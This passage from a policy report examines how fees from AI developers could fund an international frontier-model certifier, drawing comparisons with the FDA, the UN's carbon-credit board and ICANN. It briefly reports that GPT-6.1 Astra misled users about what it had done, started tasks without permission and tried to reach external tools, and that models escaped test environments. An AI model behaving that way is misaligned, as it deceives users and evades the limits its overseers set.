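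Leaving developers no rival certifier to choose would not be enough to keep the certifier strict. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors have better incentives in a market with few of them, but add that recent American experience shows even a very concentrated market needs supervision. Drug companies cannot choose a rival to the FDA, and people still argue about whether the fees they pay make it too friendly to industry.

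Developers could also refuse to take part. In Gujarat about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, although the law threatened them with closure. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others risked closure. A voluntary certifier could make no such threat, so it could be as afraid of losing a developer as a private auditor is of losing a client.

If certification were compulsory, developers could still lobby for a smaller certifier, and the PCAOB's cuts show that a compulsory fee does not protect a budget. The Indian experiment did not test this pressure, because the researchers had raised the money for the study themselves and a plant had little to gain from lobbying the government to shrink the pool.

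Back-checks would be harder to organise for AI as well. A college in Gujarat could visit a plant about ten days after the auditor and measure the same chemicals with the same equipment. National AI institutes could repeat some of a certifier's tests, but a certificate would also depend on judgements about a company's security and management. Two careful teams could disagree about those without either being biased. If the certifier reviewed ten models a year, checking 20% would also give only two cases to compare. It would make more sense to have a second team repeat part of every review.

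Paying testers for accuracy would be harder still, because it may take years to find out whether a verdict was right. The certifier could at least reward testers for finding problems that a second team confirmed, but it would have to keep the bonus small so that testers had little reason to exaggerate.

The Indian results apply most directly if the certifier does not do the testing itself. Google's proposed regulator would leave yearly audits to firms that developers pay, and SAFA may certify auditors for its founders to hire. If an international certifier worked this way, auditors would still compete for clients even though a single body oversaw them. The certifier could avoid this by assigning an assessor to each developer at a fixed fee, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But few firms would qualify, since they would need security clearances and staff who understand frontier models. If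 there were only three or four, a developer would soon know all of them, and each would expect to assess the same developer again.

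## What if income depends on approving runs and releases?

Assigning assessors at a fixed fee would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. The certifier would still have to raise its own budget every year, and even without rivals it could lose income through its own decisions. The size of that loss would depend on when its fees are due.

### Refusals, repeat submissions and pauses

A certifier's yearly income from developers is

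R = F + n(s + pa)

where F is the total it collects from a levy, n is the number of runs and releases that developers submit, s is the submission fee, p is the share of submissions it approves, and a is the approval-contingent fee. The term pa rewards approvals. The submission fee rewards volume, because the certifier earns more when developers train and release more models.

Suppose a certifier needs $200 million a year, which is within the range Curl estimated for an AI body that enforces standards. It expects 40 submissions and charges $5 million for each. The table compares its income if the full fee is due on approval, if the full fee is due on submission, and if a levy raises the $200 million instead.

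| What happens in the year | Approval-contingent fees | Submission fees | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certifier approves all 40 submissions | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| It refuses ten, and the developers do not try again | $150 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| It refuses ten, then approves them on a second try | $200 million | $250 million | $200 million |
| Developers submit nothing for six months | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million |

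If developers pay only on approval, ten refusals cost the certifier $50 million unless the developers resubmit and pass. If they pay on submission, refusals cost it nothing, and it earns an extra $50 million if all ten resubmit and pay again. Charging for resubmissions creates the opposite problem, because the certifier could earn more by finding faults too readily or raising objections one at a time.

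A six-month halt would cost the certifier $100 million in fees under either kind of fee. Under approval-contingent fees, it would lose the same amount by refusing 20 submissions. If each review used $1 million of computing, the halt would save $20 million, but the certifier would still have to pay its specialists or risk losing them to the developers. Some of the missing submissions might arrive later, but salaries would be due before then.

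The certifier therefore loses most when it gives its most cautious advice. A refusal affects one model, while a recommendation that every developer stop training would cut off most of the certifier's income. Making such a recommendation could be part of the job, since Hassabis wants his standards body to be able to coordinate a slowdown. The certifier's experts might give honest advice anyway, but they would know that some of them could lose their jobs as a result. A developer that wanted to keep training would know this too.

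If the certifier reviewed both runs and releases, a pause in training would cut its income in stages. New run submissions would stop at once, but developers could still submit models they had already trained. Release fees would stop some months later, possibly after training had resumed.

Submission fees also give weaker protection in a voluntary scheme, because developers could submit less after a year in which the certifier was strict. In the formula, n would then depend on past values of p, and the certifier would have a financial reason to approve even if a were zero.

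### How drug companies pay the FDA

The FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, and its fees avoid most of these problems. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees*, a company owes an application fee when it submits a drug for review. It pays the full fee if the FDA needs clinical data to judge whether the drug is safe and effective, and half if not. The FDA keeps the money whether it approves or refuses the drug. A company pays no second application fee to resubmit a drug that the FDA reviewed and did not approve, so the agency cannot earn more by refusing.

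The company also pays an annual programme fee for each approved product, up to five products per application. RAPS, a professional society in drug and device regulation, lists the 2027 financial year rates as $4,600,753 for a full application and $416,857 for each product. At these rates, a product brings in about as much in programme fees over 11 years on the market as its application did.

Approving more drugs does not raise the FDA's target for drug-fee income, even though its programme fees resemble an approval-contingent fee spread over many years. The law sets the target and requires the agency to raise 80% of it from programme fees and 20% from application fees. The FDA calculates each year's rates from that target, so if it approves more drugs, it divides the same total among more products and each company pays a little less per product. An extra approval can still bring in some unplanned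 money during the year. Patent offices that charge renewal fees have an incentive to approve applications, because only granted patents earn those fees.

The number of applications has only a limited effect on the target. The FDA can raise the target if it expects a lasting increase in work, but this adjustment cannot lower it below the previous year's base plus inflation and a small allowance for hiring. In the formula, most of the FDA's drug-fee income behaves like F, even though companies pay it product by product.

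According to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, application fees in 2024 came in 25% below the estimate, a shortfall of about $70 million. Programme fees exceeded their estimate by almost the same amount, so total income missed the target by only 0.12%. That was partly luck, but even without the extra programme fees, total income would have been only about 5% below target, compared with 25% for an agency funded by application fees alone.

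The FDA also keeps a reserve. The law requires it to hold at least ten weeks of operating costs and to lower its fees if the reserve exceeds 14 weeks. At the end of the 2025 financial year, the reserve held about 11.5 weeks of costs, or $335 million. If drug companies had submitted nothing for six months that year, the FDA would have lost about $148 million in application fees, a tenth of its fee revenue target. The reserve could have covered that loss. The certifier in the example would lose half of its income in a similar six-month gap.

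The fees still make the FDA heavily dependent on industry as a whole. In 2025 they paid for 77% of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on reviewing drugs, and taxpayers covered the rest. RAPS reports that user fees provide about half of the FDA's total budget, which includes its work on food. No single company can cut this income by withdrawing an application. The drug industry's main opportunity to influence the agency's fee income comes every five years.

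### Negotiating the next five years

The law that allows the FDA to collect drug fees expires every five years, and the current version runs out in September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates the fees with the industry that pays them. Holland & Knight (2026), a US law firm, explains that the agreement also includes performance goals, which commit the FDA to using the money to make reviews faster and more transparent. Congress makes the final decision, but it starts from this agreement.

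Negotiators finished their technical discussions on the next agreement, for 2028 to 2032, by 15 May 2026, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*. Consumer groups did not take part in the negotiations. The FDA met them separately, and gave them an overview of the proposed agreement at a two-hour online meeting in April, after it had been discussing the details with the industry for months. The FDA (2026) summary records the groups' concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data.

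The proposal gives some idea of what companies want in return for their fees. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes new meetings before and after factory inspections, and an outside assessment of how the FDA conducts first reviews of drugs. The assessment should help the agency and the companies reduce missed deadlines and avoidable "complete responses", the letters in which the FDA declines to approve a drug in its current form. Everyone benefits when explaining a problem early prevents a refusal, but the proposal also means that companies are negotiating with the regulator they pay over how to make refusals less frequent.

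Governments can also use the fees to favor domestic research and companies. The same proposal would halve the application fee if at least one early clinical trial took place in the United States, and would limit the small-business waiver to American companies. An international certifier that renegotiated its fees every few years could expect similar requests from countries that wanted to attract developers.

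BIO, the US biotechnology trade association, wants Congress to renew the FDA's industry fees before they expire. This is reassuring for the FDA's budget. It also suggests that companies think they get something for their money, and the most obvious benefit is faster reviews.

### Approvals just before a deadline

The FDA aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Faster review is the main defence of the fees, because patients can die waiting for a drug that works. A refusal counts towards the FDA's goal just as an approval does, so the deadline does not require leniency.

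In a 2008 study of drug approvals, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues examined whether the deadlines make reviews less careful. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that between 1993 and 2004, the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a new drug in the two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months after the deadline. Approvals had not clustered like this in the four decades before the 1992 law. Drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems.

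The FDA challenged the findings with its own statistics, CTV News reported at the time. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used a larger dataset and again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that this was linked to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, disputed that link. Lanthier and Nardinelli worked for the FDA, so they were defending their employer's record, but the question is hard to settle because the FDA withdraws few drugs for safety reasons, and a handful of cases can change the result.

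Cause and effect are hard to separate because reviewers do not handle drugs in random order. A drug with clear evidence may get an early decision, while one with conflicting results keeps reviewers busy until the deadline. The second drug would be more likely to cause trouble later even without any rush. The clustering of approvals near deadlines is good evidence that deadlines change when the FDA decides, but the evidence that deadlines make its decisions worse is weaker. It gets some support from the fact that approvals also bunch at the end of months and years, when the fee agreement sets no deadline, and those drugs too have had more safety problems.

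These studies are more relevant to the risk that companies which cannot pay for a favorable decision will bargain for a faster one. They do not show that fees buy approvals, since the FDA would have received the same application fee if it had refused the drugs. AI developers would have strong reasons to bargain for speed because delay is so expensive for them. The 30-day limit in Hassabis's plan is about a tenth of the FDA's standard review time. If a tester found something odd on day 27, the standards body would have to choose between approving a model it did not yet understand and missing its deadline, which would probably come up the next time it asked for funding.

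The case for fast reviews may also be weaker for AI than for drugs. A patient with no other treatment urgently needs a new drug, while most users of a new model can keep using the old one. A certifier could give priority to exceptions, such as a model that finds security flaws before attackers do.

### A UN board that earned money from carbon credits

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) is a rare case of an international certifier funded by fees from the projects it approved. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, created it so that richer countries could meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. A wind farm in India, for example, could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions it avoided, and sell the credits to a European power company. Project developers hired auditors to check their claims, and a UN board decided whether to register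 each project and issue its credits.

The CDM Executive Board took a share of the proceeds to cover its costs. Its *Additional Guidance Related to Registration Fee* sets this share at $0.10 for each of the first 15,000 credits that a project requests in a year and $0.20 for each additional credit. A project with a million credits would owe $198,500, compared with $1,500 for a project with 15,000. The board therefore had much more to gain from approving one very large project than dozens of small ones.

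The CDM Executive Board also charged projects a registration fee, calculated at the same rates on the credits it expected them to earn each year. For forestry projects, it capped this fee at $350,000 and waived it for projects below 15,000 tonnes a year. The fee was an advance on the charge for issuing credits. If the board refused to register a project, it kept no more than $30,000 and refunded the rest, so it lost $320,000 by rejecting a project that had paid the maximum fee. Almost all of the board's income depended on approval in some way.

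This worked very well financially while the carbon market was growing, and the CDM Executive Board described the mechanism as "self financing". The board's *Status of income and expenditure to support CDM activities* (2008) records $30.9 million in new fee income between January and 22 October 2008. Registration fees brought in $16.1 million and the share of proceeds $14.7 million. All other sources, including fees from the auditors the board accredited, contributed less than half of one percent.

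Then the price of credits collapsed, from more than €20 at times in 2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012. The recession had reduced demand, the supply of credits had kept growing, and the EU, the main buyer, had restricted which credits its companies could use. The board's charge did not fall with the price. A charge of $0.20 takes 1% of the sale when a credit sells for $20, but 40% when it sells for $0.50, and the developer still has to pay its auditor. Many developers had little reason to request credits, and the board earned nothing unless they did.

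The board survived because it had built up a large surplus in the good years, though it did so by charging projects more than certification cost. Some of the surplus was still left in 2021, when governments meeting in Glasgow decided to distribute part of it. UNFCCC (2022), the UN's climate secretariat, lists $20 million for the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change. Other money went to the Paris Agreement's new carbon market, which is replacing the CDM.

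It is much harder to tell whether the fees affected the board's decisions. Critics have long argued that the board gave credits to many projects that would have gone ahead without them, as one would expect from a body that earned money by issuing credits. But developers also chose and paid their auditors, and nobody can observe whether a wind farm would have been built without the extra income. Either problem could have led to weak approvals even if the board felt no pressure to raise money.

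Some evidence also suggests that the board was willing to lose income. In 2010 it held up credits for several chemical plants that destroyed HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, out of concern that they were producing extra gas to be paid for destroying it. Such plants were then the largest source of credits, but the board did not depend on any one of them and had money in reserve. A frontier AI certifier could have neither advantage in its first few years.

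### What the 2026 pauses could have done to a budget

AI developers' own behaviour in 2026 suggests that submissions would be irregular even if the certifier never refused anything. In August OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in Astra, its next model (Miranda 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). In September it cancelled the planned October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

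InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), based on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessors but misled users more often than the previous version about what it had and had not done. It also sometimes started tasks without permission and tried to access external tools when this could be unsafe. OpenAI had also paused training of its most promising models while it investigated recent incidents, but that pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

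Suppose OpenAI made ten of the 40 submissions in the earlier example, and so paid the certifier $50 million a year. A two-week pause would delay about $2 million in fees, which a certifier could easily absorb. The cancelled release would cost the certifier $5 million if OpenAI never submitted the model. If OpenAI stopped submitting for six months, the certifier would lose $25 million, an eighth of its budget.

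The cancelled release also shows how poorly a fee due only on approval can match the work a certifier does. If an outside certifier had spent a month testing GPT-6.1 Astra and found that it misled users, it would have earned nothing for that month, but it would have earned $5 million if it had missed the problem. A submission fee would have paid for the review either way, but only if OpenAI had submitted the model before its own tests found the faults.

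It can also be unclear how many submissions a developer owes. OpenAI plans to put GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model through further rounds of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and to build other GPT-6 models from it. A certifier could treat this as part of the original run, as one new run, or as a separate run for every round. At $5 million per run, counting five rounds separately would bring in $25 million. A certifier short of money would have a reason to do that, while the developer would have a reason to call all the rounds one run. The amount of extra training that requires a new review should be set on safety grounds, but the people setting it would know how their choice affected fees.

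Demand for certification can fall sharply even in a much larger industry. The FDA counts applications in full-fee equivalents, so one without clinical data counts as half. Drug companies paid for about 79 full-fee equivalents in the 2021 financial year and 45 in 2022, a fall of 43%. The same fall would cost the AI certifier in the example $86 million under either kind of per-run fee.

Drug companies usually have separate reasons for delaying an application, so one company can file fewer applications in a year when another files more. Frontier developers are more likely to pause runs and releases at the same time. They use similar training methods, and several of them had models escape from test environments in 2026. If one developer found that its safeguards did not work, the others might have to check their own before they continued. The certifier would then lose income from all of its large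 payers at about the same time, while governments and developers were asking it for more advice than usual.

The end of a pause could also overload the certifier. If the developers in the example resumed together after six months, they might submit 20 delayed runs and releases within a few weeks, on top of the normal number. A certifier that had laid off testers during the pause would have to review them with a smaller staff, at a time when it badly needed the fees.

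## Can a few firms fund the certifier without controlling it?

A levy would keep money coming in during a pause, but a handful of companies would still provide nearly all of it. They can easily afford to. Whether the certifier could risk upsetting one of them depends mainly on how much of the budget that company provides and on what else the certifier needs from it.

### What the work would cost

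Curl expected roughly $10 million a year from auditing 45 companies. That would cover at most a fifth of his lowest cost estimate for an enforcement body, $50 million, and about 2% of his highest, $500 million.

The cost range comes from the budgets of whole organisations such as the IAEA, which pay for inspectors, offices and legal work. The audit price of $200,000 instead comes from a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that an AI audit can cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads (a round figure), $200,000 pays for six months of one person's time and no computing. Curl wanted the fees to reduce, not replace, what governments paid.

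He also mentions that listed US companies spend an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If 45 AI companies each paid the certifier that much, it would collect $99 million, enough for a small enforcement body.

Government institutes give a rough idea of what testing costs. According to Curl, the UK's institute had a budget of £100 million (about $132 million) in 2024 and the US institute had $10 million. The British government announced its £100 million in 2023 as start-up money, so it probably covered more than one year. Neither institute had to review every frontier model or defend a refused certificate against a developer's lawyers. The closest comparison for computing costs in Curl's article is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that spent about $30 million a year on computing.

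The $200 million certifier in the earlier example could spend $120 million on 300 staff at $400,000 each, $40 million on computing for its 40 reviews, and another $40 million on secure facilities, legal work and repeat tests by a second team. Computing is the least certain item. If each review needed $5 million of computing instead of $1 million, the total would be $360 million, which is still within Curl's range.

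### Who would pay

If the certifier copied New York's thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue, the American companies most likely to exceed both would be Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon also trains its own models.

In China, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent easily exceed the revenue threshold. Alibaba reported about $137 billion for the year to March 2025, so it could be one of the largest payers. It is harder to tell which companies exceed the compute threshold, because few publish how much compute they use. DeepSeek, a smaller Chinese developer, published enough about its V3 model of December 2024 for a rough calculation. Training takes about six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens,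 so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of New York's threshold. Newer Chinese models have almost certainly used more, but a compute threshold could still include every leading American developer while missing some capable Chinese ones.

Anthropic's listing documents contain the best public accounts of any company that mainly develops AI. US rules require audited accounts for full years, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes unaudited revenue of $16.956 billion for July to September 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. A run rate projects recent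 sales over a whole year, so the company has not earned that money yet.

Anthropic's revenue run rate is almost 18 times its last audited annual revenue. A levy based on audited revenue would be hard to dispute, but in 2026 it would have charged Anthropic as if it were still a much smaller company.

OpenAI is not publicly listed, so its figures are less reliable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* relies on an unnamed source and warns that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. This measure adds current subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so it is also a kind of run rate.

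Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $127.5 billion in the same quarter and Microsoft had $92.3 billion, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. Together the four companies took in about $247 billion in three months. At that pace, the certifier's budget of $200 million a year is about 0.02% of their revenue. Anthropic alone took in $200 million every 26 hours. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, three times the certifier's yearly budget.

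A company that can pay this year may not be able to in five years. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It has also promised to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Anthropic has commitments of $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year, although The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

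Even the largest technology companies have little cash left after capital spending. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish finance site Hisse.net, puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Their operations generated $498 billion in cash over the same period. If investors lost confidence in AI, several payers could face financial trouble at the same time. They could probably still pay the certifier, but a developer at risk of failing would care much more about getting its next model approved.

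### How each formula divides the bill

The table divides $200 million among the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum, chosen because third-quarter revenue is available for all of them. The last column uses invented shares of training compute (25% for Anthropic, 35% for OpenAI, 30% for Google and 10% for Microsoft) because the companies do not publish the real ones.

| Company | Revenue, July to September 2026 | Equal shares | By total revenue | By training compute (invented shares) |
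|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $50 million | $14 million | $50 million |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion | $50 million | $8 million | $70 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $127.5 billion | $50 million | $103 million | $60 million |
| Microsoft | $92.3 billion | $50 million | $75 million | $20 million |

Charging by total revenue would make Google pay more than half of the budget, mostly because of its advertising sales. The two companies that do little besides frontier AI would together pay only 11%. The certifier could count AI revenue instead, but large companies don't report it separately. If it used Google's and Microsoft's cloud revenue as a rough substitute, Google's bill would fall to about $68 million and Anthropic's would rise to $37 million.

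This would cause new arguments about how to count revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Depending on the accounting, the same sale might appear in the revenue of both the developer and the cloud company.

Capital spending gives a different result again. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). If all of this counted as spending on general-purpose AI, Koivula and Tlaie's 0.05% levy would raise $360 million to $370 million from the four. Amazon would owe $110 million, more than twice the highest bill Koivula and Tlaie expected for any company. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, SpaceX plans to spend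 another $88.1 billion, on which it would owe $44 million.

Anthropic would owe far less, because it rents so much of its computing. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that its compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, more than half of its revenue. A charge on all computing would include this spending, but also cover the computers that run finished models for customers. A charge on training compute comes closest to the activity that creates the risk, but it is the hardest for an outsider to check.

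Economists often summarise concentration with an effective number of firms:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where each s is one firm's share. Four firms with equal shares give N = 4. The revenue-based shares in the table give only 2.4, so the certifier would depend on its payers almost as heavily as if it had two equal ones. The invented compute shares give 3.5.

Even these numbers are too optimistic, because the companies own parts of each other. Google and Amazon each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, and both Alphabet and Microsoft bought more shares alongside the listing. Microsoft also has a large stake in OpenAI. If the certifier refused an Anthropic model and the company's value fell by 1%, Google would lose more than $1 billion, five times the certifier's yearly budget. Google cannot order Anthropic to stop paying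 the certifier, since Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, but it has a financial interest in the certifier's decisions about Anthropic's models as well as its own.

### What a large payer could threaten

If the fees were voluntary, a firm's simplest threat would be to stop paying. A reserve would give the certifier time to respond. If the certifier held 14 weeks of costs, the FDA's upper limit, it would have about $54 million, enough to replace one firm's fees for a year if each firm paid an equal $50 million. If Google instead paid $103 million and then stopped, the same reserve would cover the loss for about six months. A certifier with one dominant payer therefore needs a much larger reserve, or a law that lets it collect unpaid fees.

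A developer could also leave a voluntary body. Under equal shares, the other three would then each pay $67 million instead of $50 million. That is still very little for them, so the higher fee alone would probably not drive anyone else out. They would worry more that the company that left could release models without waiting for a review. Meta's opposition to SAFA already leaves its rivals in a similar position. Because the fee is so small, a discount would be unlikely to bring the company back. It would probably want faster reviews or weaker standards, which the certifier should not grant.

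Developers required to pay would bargain over the formula. In the table, OpenAI pays $62 million more under the compute-based charge than under the revenue-based one, while Google pays $43 million less. These amounts are small enough that a developer might accept the worse formula in exchange for a shorter review or a narrower set of tests. The FDA already negotiates its fees and performance goals in one package. With only four payers, each would have much more to offer in such a deal than one company among thousands of small payers.

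A company can also leave the fee base without breaking any rule. Microsoft, for example, could stop training its own models and sell other developers' models instead. Under the revenue formula, the other three companies would then have to cover its $75 million, and Google would pay 83% of the budget. The certifier could not fairly object, because a company that no longer trains frontier models no longer needs certification, but it could ask for a year's notice before the company stopped paying.

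Mergers create similar problems. If each developer paid a fixed $50 million a year, two that merged would save $50 million a year at the certifier's expense. If the certifier divided a fixed total equally, the merged company would pay $67 million instead of $100 million, and its competitors would cover the difference. Charging by revenue or compute avoids this discount, but one board of directors would still decide on both payments.

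A limit on any one company's share would help with all of these problems. Curl cites the international lawyer Kristina Daugirdas, who recommends such limits for voluntary gifts to international organisations, along with a minimum number of donors for each project. But with only four payers, any limit below 25% would leave part of the budget uncovered. At 20%, the four could pay at most $160 million, and governments or smaller firms would have to provide the other $40 million. Their contribution would have to grow if another payer left.

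### A threat to withhold access

If taxpayers paid the whole $200 million, no developer could threaten the budget, but each would still control access to its own models. Testers need a working copy of the model, records of how it was trained and staff who can answer questions. A developer can supply these late or limit the number of tests. If a review lasts 30 days and full access starts on day 11, the testers lose a third of their time without the developer breaking any payment rule.

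Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, but no British law obliges developers to give it their models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. METR took no money from Anthropic but still let the company redact its evidence. Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators may improve access, but it is also voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will accept the evaluators unilaterally, but that any further steps to slow frontier AI development must apply across the industry.

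If a developer withholds money, the certifier can draw on a reserve, turn to other payers or go to court. But it can't get access to an unreleased model from anyone except the developer. If the developer withholds access, the certifier can refuse a certificate, which works if the developer needs one to sell the model. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer could release the model without one. The certifier could also start the review period only when its testers confirm that they have everything they asked for, so that a developer's delays would postpone its own certificate.

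Free computing combines the two kinds of dependence. If developers provided the $40 million of computing in the example as free tokens, as they do for METR, a fifth of the budget would depend on their goodwill. The certifier would do better to pay for its computing, even if the money came from a levy on the same companies. It would probably have to buy some of that computing from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, which rent out the computers that many frontier models run on. Using government computers would reduce this dependence for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but few developers would agree to copy a closed model onto someone else's machines.

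### ICANN's largest payer

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, gets about a third of its income from one American company, Verisign. ICANN collects fees under its contracts with registries, which run endings such as .com, and registrars, which sell names to the public. Verisign runs .com and .net, and pays ICANN $0.25 for each year of a .com registration and $0.75 for .net. There are more than 150 million .com names and about 12 million .net names, so Verisign pays nearly $50 million a year out of a total of roughly $145 million.

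Verisign cannot stop paying ICANN without breaking the contract that lets it run .com, its most valuable business. ICANN cannot easily replace Verisign either, because the contract normally renews unless Verisign seriously breaches it. Both would lose a lot if the relationship ended, so their disputes have been about terms.

The first major dispute began in September 2003, when Verisign started sending people who mistyped a .com or .net address to its own search page. ICANN demanded that it stop, and Verisign suspended the service within weeks. This showed that ICANN was willing to confront the most important company in its industry. Verisign sued in 2004, and they settled in 2006 with a new .com contract. The contract allowed Verisign to raise its price by up to 7% in four of the next six years and required it to pay ICANN more. Registrars, which had to pay the higher prices, objected strongly.

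A similar argument followed in 2020. The US Commerce Department had frozen the wholesale price of a .com name at $7.85 in 2012 but agreed in 2018 to let it rise again. ICANN then changed its contract with Verisign to allow increases of up to 7% in four of every six years. At the same time, Verisign promised ICANN $20 million over five years for work on internet security. Thousands of people had written to ICANN to oppose the increases. ICANN replied that it was not a price regulator and that the Commerce Department had already made the decision.

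The first increase, to $8.39, was worth about $80 million a year to Verisign. ICANN received an extra $4 million a year, less than 3% of its income, so the payment is unlikely to have bought its agreement. But accepting the money alongside a decision that benefited Verisign made the decision look much worse. An AI certifier could avoid this by refusing any extra money from a developer while negotiating with that developer or reviewing its models.

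Registrars that together pay two-thirds of ICANN's registrar fees must approve the variable part of those fees. If they refuse, ICANN can collect the money from the registries instead. Large registrars therefore have a say in the fees but cannot leave ICANN without money. An AI treaty could copy this by letting developers vote on the fee formula and applying a default formula if they fail to agree.

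This is encouraging evidence that an international body can survive with one dominant payer. So is the longer history of the International Mobile Satellite Organization, which has relied on even fewer companies. The ICANN case is weaker evidence that a certifier's verdicts would stay independent of its main payer, because ICANN does not decide every few months whether Verisign may release its next product, and a mistyped web address is far less dangerous than an unsafe AI model.

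### Smaller and open-weight developers

Curl warned that rules for the most capable models could protect established companies by making it harder for new ones to enter. Large fixed fees would make entry harder still. Going by Anthropic's own accounts, a $50 million equal share of the fees would have exceeded its entire revenue in 2023, when it was already training some of the best models. The same amount would have been 13% of its revenue in 2024 but only about 1% in 2025.

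Anthropic could probably have paid even then, because investors were covering much larger costs. The fee would have added 9% to its operating loss of $551 million in 2023, and less than 2% to its loss of $2.98 billion in 2024. A start-up with less patient investors would have found it much harder to pay. Delay could also hurt a start-up more than the fee would. A large company can keep selling its older models while it waits for a certificate, but a company with one product and costs of $10 million a month would spend $10 million during a 30-day review, twice the $5 million fee in the earlier example.

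Open-weight developers have an additional problem because other companies can run their models without paying them, so they may earn very little from a model that millions of people use. A fee per submission would be a heavy burden for them, and a charge on revenue would raise almost nothing. Reviewing an open-weight model may also cost more, because testers have to check what happens when someone removes its safeguards, and nobody can recall the model after release. Charging for every modified version would be unworkable, since users may make thousands of them. A simpler rule would be to charge the original developer once and treat a modified version as new only if it had a lot of extra training.

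Some open-weight developers are large. Meta and Alibaba have both published the weights of powerful models, and either could pay an equal share out of a few hours' revenue. A discount should therefore depend on the finances of the whole corporate group, as New York's threshold does, and not on how the developer releases its model. ICANN divides a fixed yearly sum among registrars and waives two-thirds of the charge for those that manage fewer than 350,000 domain names.

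Exempting smaller developers would cost the certifier very little. If 40 of them each paid the $200,000 in Curl's example, they would provide $8 million, or 4% of the budget. Without their money, each of the four large companies would pay $50 million instead of $48 million. The exemption would become more expensive if small developers submitted frontier models. Ten such reviews would cost $50 million, and the large companies would pay for their competitors' certificates.

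## Which fee rules separate income from verdicts?

A developer that dislikes a verdict can threaten the certifier's fees or next budget, an assessor's next contract, or a tester's future job. No single rule removes all these threats, and most rules have a loophole that a determined developer or government could use.

### Four fee schedules in a bad year

The earlier income formula covered only developers' payments. If governments add a contribution, G, the certifier's yearly income is

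R = G + F + n(s + pa)

where F is still the levy and n(s + pa) the income from submission and approval-contingent fees.

The table applies this to the certifier that needs $200 million a year and expects 40 submissions. Per-submission fees are $5 million, due either on approval or on submission. The plain levy raises all $200 million from developers, while the mixed schedule raises $160 million from them and $40 million from governments. In every case, one developer provides 35% of the developers' money, which under per-submission fees means making 14 of the 40 submissions.

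| Fee schedule | Normal year | Ten refusals, no second tries | No submissions for six months | The 35% payer stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-contingent fees | $200 million | $150 million | $100 million | $130 million |
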